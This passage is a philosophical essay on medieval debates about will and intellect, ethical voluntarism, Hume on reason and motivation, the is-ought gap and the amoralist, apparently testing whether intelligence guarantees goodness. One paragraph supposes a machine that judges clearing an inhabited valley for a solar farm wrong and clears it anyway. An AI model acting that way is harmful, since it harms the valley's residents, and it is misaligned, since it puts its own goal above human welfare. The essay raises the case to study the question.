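Peter John Olivi, a Franciscan who wrote in the decades around the condemnation, argued for free will from the way people treat one another. We resent insults, thank benefactors and feel ashamed of what we have done. Olivi thought these reactions make sense only if people could have acted otherwise, and that without free will human beings would be no more than intellectual beasts. He also held that the will keeps its power to choose the opposite at the moment of choosing. His argument shows that we treat people as free, but an intellectualist can accept this and still deny that freedom includes the power to reject one's own best judgement.

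John Duns Scotus (c. 1265–1308) combined Olivi's view of choice with Anselm's two wills, which he called the affection for advantage and the affection for justice. An angel with only the affection for advantage would pursue its own good as hard as it could, and would be blameless because it could do nothing else. Scotus thought that the will is free because the affection for justice can restrain this pursuit. Anselm had taught that Lucifer lost his justice when he fell, but for Scotus the affection for justice belongs to the will itself, so even a devil keeps it.

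According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Chapter 3, “Eudaemonism,” Section 3.2.2*, Scotus distinguished loving God for himself, loving union with God, and loving the satisfaction that this union brings. Scotus's Lucifer started by loving union with God, which is good, but came to love it inordinately, as his own advantage. In a passage that Sydney Penner translates, the Jesuit Francisco Suárez reports that Scotus preferred to call this self-satisfaction a kind of spiritual lust rather than pride in the strict sense. Aquinas had insisted that an angel's first sin could only be pride, which he defined as refusing to be subject to a superior when subjection is due. On Aquinas's account, Lucifer will not take his happiness from God.

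Duns Scotus also argued that even the best possible object does not compel the will. In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, he considers an argument from the Persian philosopher Avicenna that the will must enjoy the ultimate end once the intellect has grasped it, because delight is the union of a thing with what suits it, and the ultimate end necessarily suits the will. Scotus replies that the will has some control over what the intellect thinks about, so if it had to love the highest good whenever the intellect grasped it, it would keep the intellect fixed on that good for as long as possible. But people think about God for a while and then their minds wander. An intellectualist could blame this on the body, which gets tired and hungry. That explanation would not apply to angels, but there are no observations of how long angels can concentrate.

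Scotus thought that people can decline to pursue happiness but cannot actively reject it or want misery for its own sake. William of Ockham, a younger Franciscan, rejected this limit. He argued that a person can will not to exist and therefore can will not to be happy, since nobody can be happy without existing. He also held that a person can will something evil while judging it to be evil. If Ockham is right, no amount of insight guarantees how a person will act.

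### Whether such a choice makes sense

*Relations between Intellect and Will* points out that intellectualists and voluntarists both held that nobody can will what they do not know. But intellectualists could still object that a choice against one's best judgement is unintelligible. Suppose Lucifer judges that loyalty is best, all things considered, and then rebels. He cannot explain this by saying that rebellion looked better, because it did not. He might say that he wanted happiness at once, but he has already weighed that reason and found it insufficient. His rebellion then seems more like an involuntary movement, for which he would not deserve blame, than a choice.

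Scotus can reply that Lucifer did have a reason to rebel, because rebellion appealed to his affection for advantage. Loyalty appealed to his affection for justice, so either choice would have made sense. Scotus says there is no further reason why the will follows one affection over the other, except that the will is the will. He compares asking for one to asking why heat heats. This reply works only if justice and advantage do not belong on the single scale of value that Socrates used in the *Protagoras*. If they did, Lucifer would have chosen a smaller amount of the same thing.

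Philosophers still argue about Lucifer's fall. Wood, in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, separates the "hard problem" of how Lucifer's choice could be free and morally significant from the "harder problem" of how it could be rational by his own lights. His solution to the harder problem draws on consumer preference theory, an economic account of how buyers rank combinations of goods. Barnwell replies that the solution undermines itself and that the harder problem returns. Such a model can help the voluntarist only if a person can prefer something other than what he judges best, which is the point in dispute.

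Hause notes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that voluntarists struggle to explain how a will can move itself, while intellectualists struggle to explain why natural causes do not determine the intellect and, through it, the will. An intellectualist who accepts that natural causes do determine both can make Lucifer's choice very intelligible, but must also accept that he could not have chosen otherwise.

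### Whether God's will makes things good

Aquinas thought that God alone is by nature unable to go wrong, because God's will answers to no higher rule. He compared God to an engraver whose hand is itself the standard for engraving, and who therefore cannot engrave badly. That comparison raises the question of whether things are good only because God wills them. Philosophers also use "voluntarism" for the view that they are. Schierbaum and Müller's *Varieties of Voluntarism in Medieval and Early Modern Philosophy* distinguishes psychological voluntarism, which concerns whether the will has to follow the intellect, from ethical voluntarism, which concerns whether a will, usually God's, makes things right or good. A person could accept ethical voluntarism and reject psychological voluntarism, by believing that an act is best only because God commands it and that people always do what they judge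 best. Aquinas rejected ethical voluntarism, and called it blasphemous to say that justice depends simply on God's will.

The question goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks Euthyphro, who claims to be an expert on piety, whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether things are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says that the gods love them because they are pious. Socrates points out that a thing is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a thing is carried because somebody carries it. If the gods love pious things because they are pious, the piety explains the love and so cannot consist in it. Later writers posed the same dilemma about God and goodness. If God wills things because they are good, he answers to a standard he did not make. If they are good because he wills them, it seems he could have made cruelty good.

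Scotus thought that God could not make it right to hate God, but could have given different commands about how people should treat one another. Hare's *Scotus on Morality and Nature* (2000) presents this as a divine command theory combined with an ethics grounded in human nature. Ockham went further in his commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time. He wrote that theft, adultery and even hatred of God are wrong because God has forbidden them, and that a person could earn merit by doing them if God commanded it. The acts would then need new names, because words like "theft" already imply that the act is forbidden.

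Ockham was describing what God could do, not what God would do. Ockham later pointed out that no one could carry out a command not to love God, since obeying God for his own sake is a way of loving him. He also held that a virtuous act must agree with right reason. Scholars still disagree about how much of his ethics rests on God's commands.

Leibniz gave a famous objection to ethical voluntarism in his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686). If "good" only means "willed by God", then to praise God for doing good is to say that he did what he willed, and he would have been just as praiseworthy for doing the opposite. Leibniz added that every act of will presupposes a prior reason, using an intellectualist view of the will to support his view of goodness. In a later essay on justice, he imagined an invisible, highly intelligent and thoroughly malicious power ruling the world. People might have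 to honour this power out of fear, but it would still be evil, and anyone who thinks that the supreme ruler's will makes things right has trouble explaining why.

A defender of Ockham can answer that we praise God for his love and generosity, not for meeting a moral standard. But Leibniz could ask what makes love more praiseworthy than malice. If love is better only because God prefers it, the praise is empty again. If love is better in itself, at least one moral truth does not depend on God's will.

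Ethical voluntarism fits badly with the realism premise, because it makes moral truths depend on what God wants. It also threatens the knowledge premise. Leibniz thought that the rules of justice are necessary truths like those of arithmetic, which a good enough mind could work out for itself. If right conduct depends instead on commands that God was free to give or withhold, even the most intelligent creature could not deduce it and would have to learn it from God.

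## Hume on reason, motivation and "ought"

In lectures he gave in 1705, the English clergyman Samuel Clarke agreed with Leibniz that moral truths are as necessary as those of mathematics. His main argument is in *Proposition I*, a text from the lectures that CCEL hosts online. Clarke says that people and things stand in relations that make some actions fitting and others unfitting. For example, it is fitter for someone with power over an innocent man's life to save the man than to let him die, even without having promised him anything. Clarke thought that doubting this was like insisting that a crooked line is straight.

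Clarke comes close to accepting all five premises of the argument from intelligence to goodness. He holds that moral truths do not depend even on God's will, and that all intelligent beings see them unless their understanding is very imperfect or depraved. This knowledge directs their wills, unless self-interest or passion has corrupted them. He also denies that anything destructive of mankind's general welfare is truly good. He concludes that God always does what is best, because nothing can deceive or corrupt God, and that more perfect creatures do what is best more steadily.

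The exception for corrupted wills is large. Clarke thought that people cannot help assenting to a plain moral truth, just as they cannot help assenting to a proof they understand, but that they can refuse to act on the moral truth. As evidence that even the wicked assent, he says that the most hardened robber would rather get the same money without murdering anyone, even if he were sure to escape punishment. If Clarke is right about this, the robber's preference gives some support to the motivation premise, though a simple dislike of bloodshed would explain it equally well. It does not support the strength premise, because the robber still murders when he sees no other way to get the money.

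David Hume attacked this kind of view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he describes opponents who believe in "eternal fitnesses and unfitnesses of things" that are the same for every rational being and bind even God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*, Hume is attacking theories like Clarke's. He makes two easily confused objections. One is about what moves people to act, and the other is about whether conclusions containing "ought" follow from premises without it.

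### Why reason alone moves nobody

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that the impulse to act comes from a passion, his word for emotions and desires, and that reasoning only directs it. He divides reasoning into two kinds. Demonstrative reasoning compares ideas, as in mathematics. A merchant adds up his account with someone to learn what sum will settle it, but the total would not move him if he did not care about his debts. Probable reasoning uses experience to discover causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another does not move a person who is indifferent to both.

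Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can do that, and reason cannot produce one. This is why he calls reason "the slave of the passions". When people seem to master a passion by reasoning, he thinks a calm passion has overcome a violent one. Calm passions include benevolence, love of life and kindness to children, and people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. Hume would therefore say that love of life, rather than reason as Plato thought, holds back the thirsty man who refuses to drink.

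Hume also argues that passions cannot conflict with reason because they do not represent anything. A belief is true or false depending on whether it matches what it represents, but Hume says that being angry, like being more than five feet tall, does not refer to anything else. This is hard to accept, since people are usually angry with someone about something. Hume allows that a passion can rest on a false belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it tastes bad. He may also choose the wrong way to get it. Hume says that, strictly speaking, only the man's judgement is unreasonable in these cases, not his passion.

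If a person makes neither mistake, his desires are not unreasonable. Hume therefore says that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He could still call a man with this preference vicious, but he thought that such criticism comes from feeling.

### The argument from motivation

In Book 3 Hume uses this account of reason against Clarke's view of moral knowledge.

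1. Moral judgements move people to act.
2. Reason alone never moves anyone to act.
3. So reason alone does not discover what is right and wrong.

The argument works only if the first premise means that moral judgements move people *on their own*. If they also need a desire, reason could still produce the judgement while the desire provides the impulse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that Hume gives no support for this stronger claim. He says only that teaching morality would be pointless if it had no influence, and that experience shows people act from a sense of duty and avoid actions they think unjust.

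Charles Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, replies that the same is true of health warnings. Printing "smoking kills" on cigarette packets would be pointless if it had no influence, and some people do give up smoking because of it. But the belief that smoking kills moves them only because they do not want to die. Moral beliefs might work in the same way, since parents teach children to want to do right as well as telling them what is right.

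Hume's first premise is therefore a form of internalism, though a weaker one than motivational internalism. As Pigden notes, Hume says that moral opinions often move people, not that they always do. But an externalist rejects even this weaker claim, so a moral realist can avoid Hume's argument by becoming an externalist.

A realist who escapes this way gives up the motivation premise, because knowing the moral facts then moves only those who have the right desire. As Hume wrote, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." To show that right and wrong are laws for every rational mind, Clarke would have to prove that knowing them necessarily influences every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. Hume held that people learn about causes only from experience and should not extend what they learn beyond it. So even if moral knowledge reliably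 moved human beings, we could infer little about how it would move other rational minds, such as angels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Clarke's behalf that he never thought evaluations cause motivation. In his view, evaluations give the agent reasons, and the agent causes the act of will. This answers the charge that perceiving a moral relation cannot by itself move the will. But it leaves Clarke with little basis for his confidence that every uncorrupted will follows reason. If a "corrupted" will just means one that fails to follow reason, his claim is true by definition and does not help predict what a given mind will do.

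### Whether a belief can motivate by itself

A realist who keeps the motivation premise must instead deny Hume's claim about reason and hold that some beliefs motivate people on their own. Hume's own theory may contain an example, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he says elsewhere in the *Treatise* that believing a pleasure or pain is coming produces desire or aversion. *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (Radcliffe 2008) describes Rachel Cohon's reading, in which Hume denies that reason alone motivates but allows that beliefs do.

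Modern philosophers who take the stricter line defend what they call the Humean theory of motivation, the view that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. Pigden points out that the theory also has to limit where desires come from. If a belief could create a wholly new desire, which then led to an action, the belief would still be the original source of the action. The theory must therefore say that beliefs create new desires only for the means to things a person already wants.

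Michael Smith gave the best-known modern defence of the Humean theory of motivation in a 1987 article and in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He relies on the idea that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit", which can be illustrated with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective can fix it by changing what he wrote. Desires are like the shopping list, and beliefs are like the detective's record.

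Smith explains this in terms of what the two states tend to do. A belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when one sees that it is open, whereas a desire for the door to be shut tends to persist and disposes one to shut it. He then argues that every motive includes a desire, because having a motive involves having a goal, having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and any such state is a desire.

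One objection is that a single state might have both directions of fit, toward different things. Anna's judgement could be both a belief *that* it is right to return the wallet and a desire *to* return it. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". Smith, who accepts a conditional form of internalism, replies that it is always possible to have the belief without the desire. For example, a woman who becomes severely depressed may lose all inclination to help her friends while still believing that she ought to.

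In a 1978 paper, John McDowell gives a reason to doubt that her belief stays the same. He thinks that a virtuous person's way of seeing a situation can be enough to move her, and that someone who is not moved does not see the situation in quite the same way. If two guests notice that a third is sitting alone and only one of them goes over, McDowell can say that the other has not fully taken in the third guest's loneliness. This is close to Aristotle's account of the weak-willed man, and it has a similar problem. No case could count against it unless we can tell who sees clearly without relying on how they act.

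In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel grants that whenever people act intentionally, we can say they wanted to, but he denies that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us, while others result from recognising a reason. Suppose a man learns that he will have to work in Italy next year, and signs up for Italian lessons. He now wants to learn Italian, but on Nagel's view he may want this *because* he sees that he will have a reason to speak it. A Humean will answer that the man already wanted his future to go well. Nagel would say that this concern, too, may consist in treating his future reasons as reasons for him now. Nagel makes a parallel argument about other people's reasons.

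Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He thinks a complete motive can consist of beliefs about how things are and how they would be if one acted. On his view, desiring something is just being moved by the difference between the two. Dancy allows that a belief that moves someone by itself one day may fail to move her on another, so the depressed woman is not a counterexample. But this makes his view less useful for defending the motivation premise, which requires that moral knowledge motivate every mind that has it.

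Neil Sinhababu defends the Humean theory in *Humean Nature* (2017) by treating it as empirical psychology. He argues that desires not only produce actions but also make the thought of getting what we want pleasant, direct our attention towards it, and grow stronger when we picture it vividly. People who act from duty often show the same signs. Anna may feel pleased when she imagines the owner's relief, find that her thoughts keep returning to the wallet, and feel a stronger pull when she sees the family photograph inside. Sinhababu concludes that a desire motivates her, and that we need no further kind of motivation to explain what she does.

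This is good evidence that Anna has a desire, but Nagel would agree that she has one. The dispute is over whether her belief could have produced it without an earlier desire. Sinhababu argues that apparent cases of this can be traced to desires the person already had. It is difficult to show whether he is right, because people have so many standing desires that one nearly always fits. Some moral realists, including Michael Huemer in *Moral Motivation*, a post based on his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, hold that reason can produce moral judgements that motivate independently of desire.

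### From "is" to "ought"

Hume also attacked Clarke's comparison between ethics and geometry. He asked which of the relations that reason can discover make an act right or wrong. When a young oak grows up under its parent and eventually kills it, the two trees stand in the same relation as a child and the parent he murders, yet nobody blames the oak. The oak did not choose to kill its parent, but Hume argued that choice only gives the killing a different cause and leaves the relation unchanged. Clarke could reply that the child also betrays someone who trusted him, which a tree cannot do. Hume would then ask what this further relation is and why it makes the act wrong.

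Hume thought that people find the wrongness of a murder only when they notice their own feeling of disapproval. He compared vice and virtue to colours, which the science of his day took to be perceptions in the mind. This view makes moral truths depend on how people feel, so it is not moral realism. But it is not obviously non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are neither true nor false. Pigden points out that nobody considers Hume a non-cognitivist about colours.

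At the end of the same discussion, Hume remarks that writers on morality reason about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly start to use "ought" and "ought not". He says that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that these writers should explain how it can follow from others that are entirely different. Clarke seems open to this complaint when he says that people ought to worship God because God is infinitely superior to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if "superior" means more powerful, the reason seems irrelevant, and if it already has a moral meaning, the argument is circular.

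Most twentieth-century readers took Hume to be stating the is-ought gap, the claim that no "ought" follows from purely factual premises. Some philosophers call this Hume's Law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think Hume meant only that people could not first discover virtue and vice without feeling. On this reading, someone who already has moral concepts could draw moral conclusions from facts about people's characters, as Hume himself often does.

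The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior challenged the is-ought gap in 1960 with an example about tea, which Pigden (2025) sets out as a dilemma in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*. From "Tea-drinking is common in England", it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. If this "either–or" sentence is a moral claim, a moral claim follows from a plain fact. If it is not, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, "Tea-drinking is *not* common in England", to conclude that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim. Either way, the gap as people usually state it does not exist.

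Nobody thinks we can learn ethics this way, so logicians have tried to say what is wrong with it. Pigden's own repair, published in 1989, starts from the fact that the first inference stays valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs", so the moral words there are idle. He proved that moral words are always idle in this way when they appear in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises. As he admits, his proof works only if "ought" is not a word of logic, like "not" or "all". In 1997 Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result with "ought" treated as a logical word.

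Gillian Russell (2023), in *Barriers to Entailment*, offers a more general solution. Logicians often treat "People ought to keep promises" as true when people keep their promises in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where things are as they should be. Changing which worlds count as ideal can change whether people ought to keep promises, but not whether tea-drinking is common in England. Russell proves that if such changes never affect the truth of the premises but can affect the truth of the conclusion, the premises do not entail the conclusion, unless they guarantee that it stays true whichever worlds count as ideal.

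Prior's first inference falls under this exception. If tea-drinking is common in England, the "either–or" sentence is true no matter which worlds are ideal. His second inference does not break the rule, because whether its two premises are both true depends on which worlds are ideal. When tea-drinking is not common, both premises are true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot.

John Searle tried in 1964 to derive an "ought" from an "is" without such logical tricks. In his example, Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." Under ordinary conditions, Jones has thereby promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation to pay, and therefore, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Each step seems to rely only on facts about what happened and what words mean.

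R. M. Hare replied that the step from promising to obligation depends on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises, and not just on the meaning of a word. Similarly, a historian can report that an old code of honour obliged a gentleman to fight when challenged to a duel, without thinking that he really ought to have fought. If "promise" only describes a social practice, it follows only that Jones ought to pay according to that practice, but if it implies a real obligation, the claim that Jones promised is already partly moral. Searle could answer that people who use the word sincerely have accepted the practice, but then their acceptance supplies the moral premise. Russell also replies to proposed counterexamples that use speech acts such as promising.

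A careful version of the is-ought gap therefore seems to survive, but it does not show that there are no moral facts. The proof in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) also covers the claims that nothing about the future follows from premises about the past, and that no universal conclusion follows from particular cases. Russell argues that the case for Hume's Law is as strong as the case for these claims. But as Pigden says, nobody infers from them that statements about the future or about all cases cannot be true. The gap is also compatible with the non-moral facts completely determining the moral facts. Even if two acts that are alike in every other way must also be alike morally, this is not a truth of logic.

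The gap does limit the knowledge premise. Someone who knew every non-moral fact, and drew every conclusion that logically follows, would still have no substantive moral conclusions until she added a moral premise or reasoned non-deductively. Clarke thought that the first moral premises were self-evident, and Kantians hope to find one in what it is to be a rational agent. A gap of this kind need not make moral knowledge impossible, since people learn about the future by generalising from the past even though their conclusions do not follow logically. But people can check their predictions against what happens, and realists disagree about what, if anything, provides a similar check in ethics.

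## The amoralist: judging an act wrong and not caring

Clarke's hardened robber would still rather get the money without killing anyone. Another robber might have no such preference. He agrees that murder is wrong, can explain why, and can say which of two murders would be worse, but none of this gives him any inclination not to commit one. Philosophers call him an amoralist. Unlike Medea or Leontius, he feels no conflict, and unlike Aristotle's self-indulgent man, he has no mistaken principle that permits what he does.

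In the 1980s the American philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to argue against motivational internalism, first in a paper and then in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). Because internalists think the connection between moral judgement and motivation is necessary, a single possible amoralist would refute them, even if none has ever lived. Brink thinks we can easily imagine one. He describes someone who regards certain demands as really moral, not just conventional, "and yet remains unmoved" (quoted in *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism*, 2005).

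The amoralist is a counterexample to internalism only if his indifference is complete. Lenman (1999) points out in *The Externalist and the Amoralist* that a man who thinks swearing is wrong might swear all day but still tell his children not to, or vote for the No Swearing Party. That man has some moral motivation, so internalists can account for him. They can also say that an apparent amoralist has a motivation too weak for anyone to notice, including himself.

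Nearly all internalists now regard moral motivation as defeasible, but they disagree about whether it can be missing altogether. Strong internalists say it is always present, whatever state the person is in. Conditional internalists say only that it is present in people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational. The labels vary between authors. Lenman denies that amoralists are possible but calls his view "weak" internalism, because it does not imply that people always do what they judge right.

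### Using "wrong" in inverted commas

R. M. Hare suggested in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that people sometimes use moral words only to report what others think. Writers can mark this use with inverted commas. *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2017) gives the example of someone who dislikes the local customs and writes that "justice" around here involves a remarkable number of public beatings. She is not calling the beatings just. If the robber uses "wrong" in this way, he means that people call murder wrong, and nobody would expect that claim about society to motivate him.

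Brink replies that this does not take the amoralist seriously. In support of Brink, one could imagine an amoralist who concludes that it is wrong to eat fish when nobody around him agrees. He cannot simply be reporting local opinion. Lenman answers that the amoralist may think he understands his neighbours' moral code better than they do, just as an atheist may think he understands Scripture better than believers do. But this answer works only for modest disagreements. If the amoralist's verdicts were very strange, Lenman thinks we would no longer know what he was talking about.

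Sigrún Svavarsdóttir gives a different argument in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999). Her example is Patrick, who seems fully competent at moral thinking but shows no tendency to care whether he acts on his conclusions. As Wallace (2001) explains in a review, she treats Patrick's behaviour as something to investigate. He might be using moral words in inverted commas, he might have a very faint motivation, or he might mean what he says and not care. Internalists exclude the last explanation, and Svavarsdóttir argues that they need to justify this and cannot do so without assuming internalism. Her argument shows that pointing to another possible explanation is not enough to rule out that Patrick is an amoralist, though it does not prove that he is one.

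Lenman tries to provide the missing justification with a story about a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are much better than we are at discovering moral facts. Their universities have morality departments, where "moral scientists" record these facts out of pure curiosity, and nobody lets the results affect what they want or do. Lenman finds the story preposterous and says that it shouldn't seem so if externalism is true. He explains that people can report what others call good only if someone calls things good in the ordinary sense, because if everyone used "good" to mean only "what others call good", there would be nothing to report.

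An externalist can agree with this last point but deny that it applies to Amorality, where the scientists are supposed to be investigating what *is* good. Whether such an investigation is absurd seems to depend on what goodness is. If it has to do with how well creatures' lives go, the scientists could study it much as we study ant colonies. Lenman would say that they are then studying something that coincides with goodness, but not goodness itself. He compares them to aliens who never eat. These aliens might discover a property that all delicious food has, and publish findings that delight our chefs, but they would not be judging any food delicious.

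### Whether the amoralist has moral concepts

Lenman's comparison suggests that the amoralist does not really understand what "wrong" means. Michael Smith defends this reply in *The Moral Problem*, where he says that amoralists try to make moral judgements but fail (quoted in Bromwich 2013). He compares them to a woman who has been blind from birth but has a device that lets her reliably identify colours by touch. She can sort red tomatoes from green ones, but many people would deny that she has fully mastered the word "red", because she has never seen the colour.

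Others would say that she has mastered it, so the comparison does not settle the matter. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, mention the more radical possibility that philosophers on the two sides have different concepts of moral judgement. Each side could then be right about its own concept.

Hare and Smith both protect strong internalism, but they concede a lot to do so. They allow that someone could identify right and wrong acts with perfect accuracy and be indifferent to the difference, and deny only that this person's words express real moral judgements. The machine described earlier, whose goal is to build a solar farm in an inhabited valley, might classify clearing the valley as wrong, along with every other wrong act, and clear it anyway. A strong internalist can say that the machine never *judged* the act wrong, but that would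 not make the people in the valley any safer.

The motivation premise would then be true, but the knowledge premise would be much harder to defend. A mind that classified acts accurately but lacked the appropriate concern would have no moral knowledge. Anyone who expects intelligence to produce goodness would have to show that intelligence produces this concern. In Lenman's comparison, the aliens lack a sense of taste, and further research into food would not give them one.

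### Conditional internalism

The depressed woman who loses all inclination to help her friends is harder to explain away, because it seems odd to say that she has forgotten what "ought" means or has become insincere. Many internalists therefore accept that people can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, but only if they fail to meet some condition. Björklund and colleagues describe three popular candidates for this condition: being psychologically normal, being practically rational, and being perceptive enough to grasp an act's moral features fully.

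Conditional internalists have difficulty stating a condition that makes their view both informative and true. If being "practically rational" just means being motivated to do what one judges best, they are claiming only that moral judgements motivate people whose judgements about what is best motivate them, which is trivial. If the condition is more independent of motivation, such as being sane, clear-headed and competent with moral words, their claim is substantial but open to counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor and then decides that she has done enough. She still believes that she ought to continue but no longer has any motivation to do so, and she is neither depressed nor confused.

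Some internalists respond by loosening the connection further. On their view, which Björklund and colleagues call deferred internalism, a judgement can count as moral if related judgements come with motivation, either earlier in the person's life or in her community. This fits the aid worker. It also fits Milton's Satan in *Paradise Lost*, whom the philosopher Simon Blackburn discusses, since Satan had good motives before he fell. But if other people's motivation is enough, someone could learn moral language from them and make moral judgements without ever caring about morality.

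Wallace proposes a version of internalism based on reasons. If morality gives everyone reasons to act, then moral requirements motivate anyone who deliberates correctly and is otherwise rational. Patrick may accept that he has reason to help persecuted strangers but be too depressed to care, in which case he is irrational. Or he may accept that he is morally obliged to help them but deny that this gives him any reason to. He would then be mistaken about reasons, but he would not be contradicting himself or misusing the word "obliged". Wallace admits that his version reveals little about the nature of moral judgement, because it depends on the substantial claim that morality gives people reasons.

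Conditional internalism therefore supports the motivation premise only for minds that meet the condition. If the condition is psychological normality, the standard is presumably human, and a mind with a different origin might not meet it. If the condition is practical rationality, perhaps every highly intelligent mind must meet it, but this follows easily only if "rational" means good at reasoning and planning. Conditional internalists usually mean something more demanding, and the amoralist seems to reason and plan quite well.

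### Smith's puzzle

Smith thinks that the disagreement between internalists and externalists is one part of a larger puzzle, which gives *The Moral Problem* its title. Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the three claims that create it. In simpler words, they are:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact, namely what it is right to do.
2. If someone judges that it is right to do something, then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
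3. People are motivated only when they have a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate states.

Each claim is plausible, but the three seem inconsistent. As Strandberg explains, the first two imply a necessary connection between certain beliefs and desires, and the third rules this out. Smith means "other things being equal" to exclude only people who are in some way practically irrational. If the phrase also excluded anyone who happens not to care about morality, there would be no conflict, and externalists could accept all three claims.

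Non-cognitivists such as Hare reject the first claim, because they take moral judgements to express attitudes rather than beliefs. If they are right, there are no moral facts for a more intelligent mind to discover, and the realism premise fails. Externalists reject the second claim. McDowell, Nagel and others reject the third, which comes from the Humean theory of motivation, and say that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. Russ Shafer-Landau rejects the second and the third. He holds that moral beliefs can motivate without a prior desire but do not always do so, for example when someone is exhausted or severely depressed.

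Smith tries to keep all three. He proposes that believing an act is right means believing that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Someone who believes this and has no desire to do it is irrational by her own standards. The belief and the desire remain separate states, as the third claim requires, because irrational people can have one without the other. But there are objective facts about what is right only if fully rational people would end up wanting the same things, however different their starting points. That depends on whether reasoning can correct what people want for its own sake. Smith returns to this question thirty years later in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024).

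Jon Tresan reconciles the claims while assuming less about moral beliefs. Every planet orbits a star because we only call an object a planet if it does, not because its nature forces it to. Tresan suggests that a belief similarly counts as a moral belief only if motivation accompanies it, either in the believer or, as he prefers, in the believer's community. This makes internalism compatible with almost any account of moral beliefs. But a planet that drifts away from its star is still the same object, and on this view a belief that loses its accompanying motivation could still have the same content.

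Defenders of the argument from intelligence to goodness need the first two claims, so they have to either reject the Humean theory, as McDowell does, or reconcile it with those claims, as Smith does. Tresan's reconciliation will not be enough, because it does not show that the belief *produces* the motivation.

### Whether externalists turn good people into fetishists

Smith's main argument against externalism concerns good people rather than amoralists. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who has protested outside an abortion clinic. When Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop. Internalists can explain this by saying that moral judgements themselves bring motivation. Externalists must identify a desire that explains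 both why Jones protested and why she stopped.

Smith thinks the only candidate is a desire to do whatever is right. Philosophers call this a *de dicto* desire, meaning a desire to do what is right under that description. A *de re* desire is a desire for the particular things that are in fact right, such as comforting a friend. If the *de dicto* desire were a person's only basic moral motive, she would visit a sick friend because visiting was right, and would be just as happy to do something else if that were right instead. Smith calls this "a fetish or moral vice". He says good people care directly about their friends, and about things like justice and equality.

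Svavarsdóttir agrees that good people want to be moral, but denies that this makes them fetishists. Someone who wants to do right can also care directly about honesty and about other people. She need not be thinking about rightness when she helps, because the desire to be moral may only explain why judging that she ought to help led her to want to help. The new desire can also become independent of the desire to be moral. A man might start visiting a neglected aunt because he thinks he ought to, and after a few months go because he enjoys her company.

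David Copp adds that externalists do not need to posit a general desire to do right. A good person might instead be disposed to want whatever she judges to be right, and an amoralist would lack this disposition. In *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), Hallvard Lillehammer denies that caring directly about the things that are right is always morally better than caring about doing right as such. A police officer who loves his brother, for instance, may need a concern for doing right as such when the brother becomes a suspect.

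These replies seem to me sufficient to answer Smith's original charge, though philosophers still discuss it, including Bosco (2025).

 

Wallace accepts Svavarsdóttir's answer but raises a different worry. If nothing makes it appropriate to care about morality, the desire to be moral is optional, like a taste for clams, and morality might be a kind of collective fetish. An externalist can reply that people have good reasons to be moral, and that amoralists fail to respond to them. The externalist must then explain where those reasons come from, but need not hold that moral judgements motivate everyone who makes them.

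### Mackie's argument from queerness

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought the link between moral facts and motivation was a reason to doubt that moral facts exist. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he accepts that moral judgements are beliefs about objective values but argues that these beliefs are all false, a position called error theory. One of his arguments, the argument from queerness, starts from what an objective value would have to be like.

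Mackie's model for objective value is Plato's Form of the Good. On his reading of the *Republic*, philosophers who know this Form will pursue the good whatever else they want, which is why Plato trusts them with unchecked power. Mackie says that anyone acquainted with an objective good would pursue it because it has "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, not because of some desire they happened to have. He mentions Clarke's relations of fitness as another example.

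Nothing else we know of is like this. A person can learn that a river is deep or that 17 is prime and not care. Mackie adds that we would need a special faculty to detect objective values, unlike our ordinary ways of learning about the world. He concludes that such values probably do not exist. Strangeness alone is weak evidence against them, since physicists have come to accept many strange things. But physicists did so because of measurements they could not otherwise explain, and Mackie thinks we can explain people's moral beliefs without objective values.

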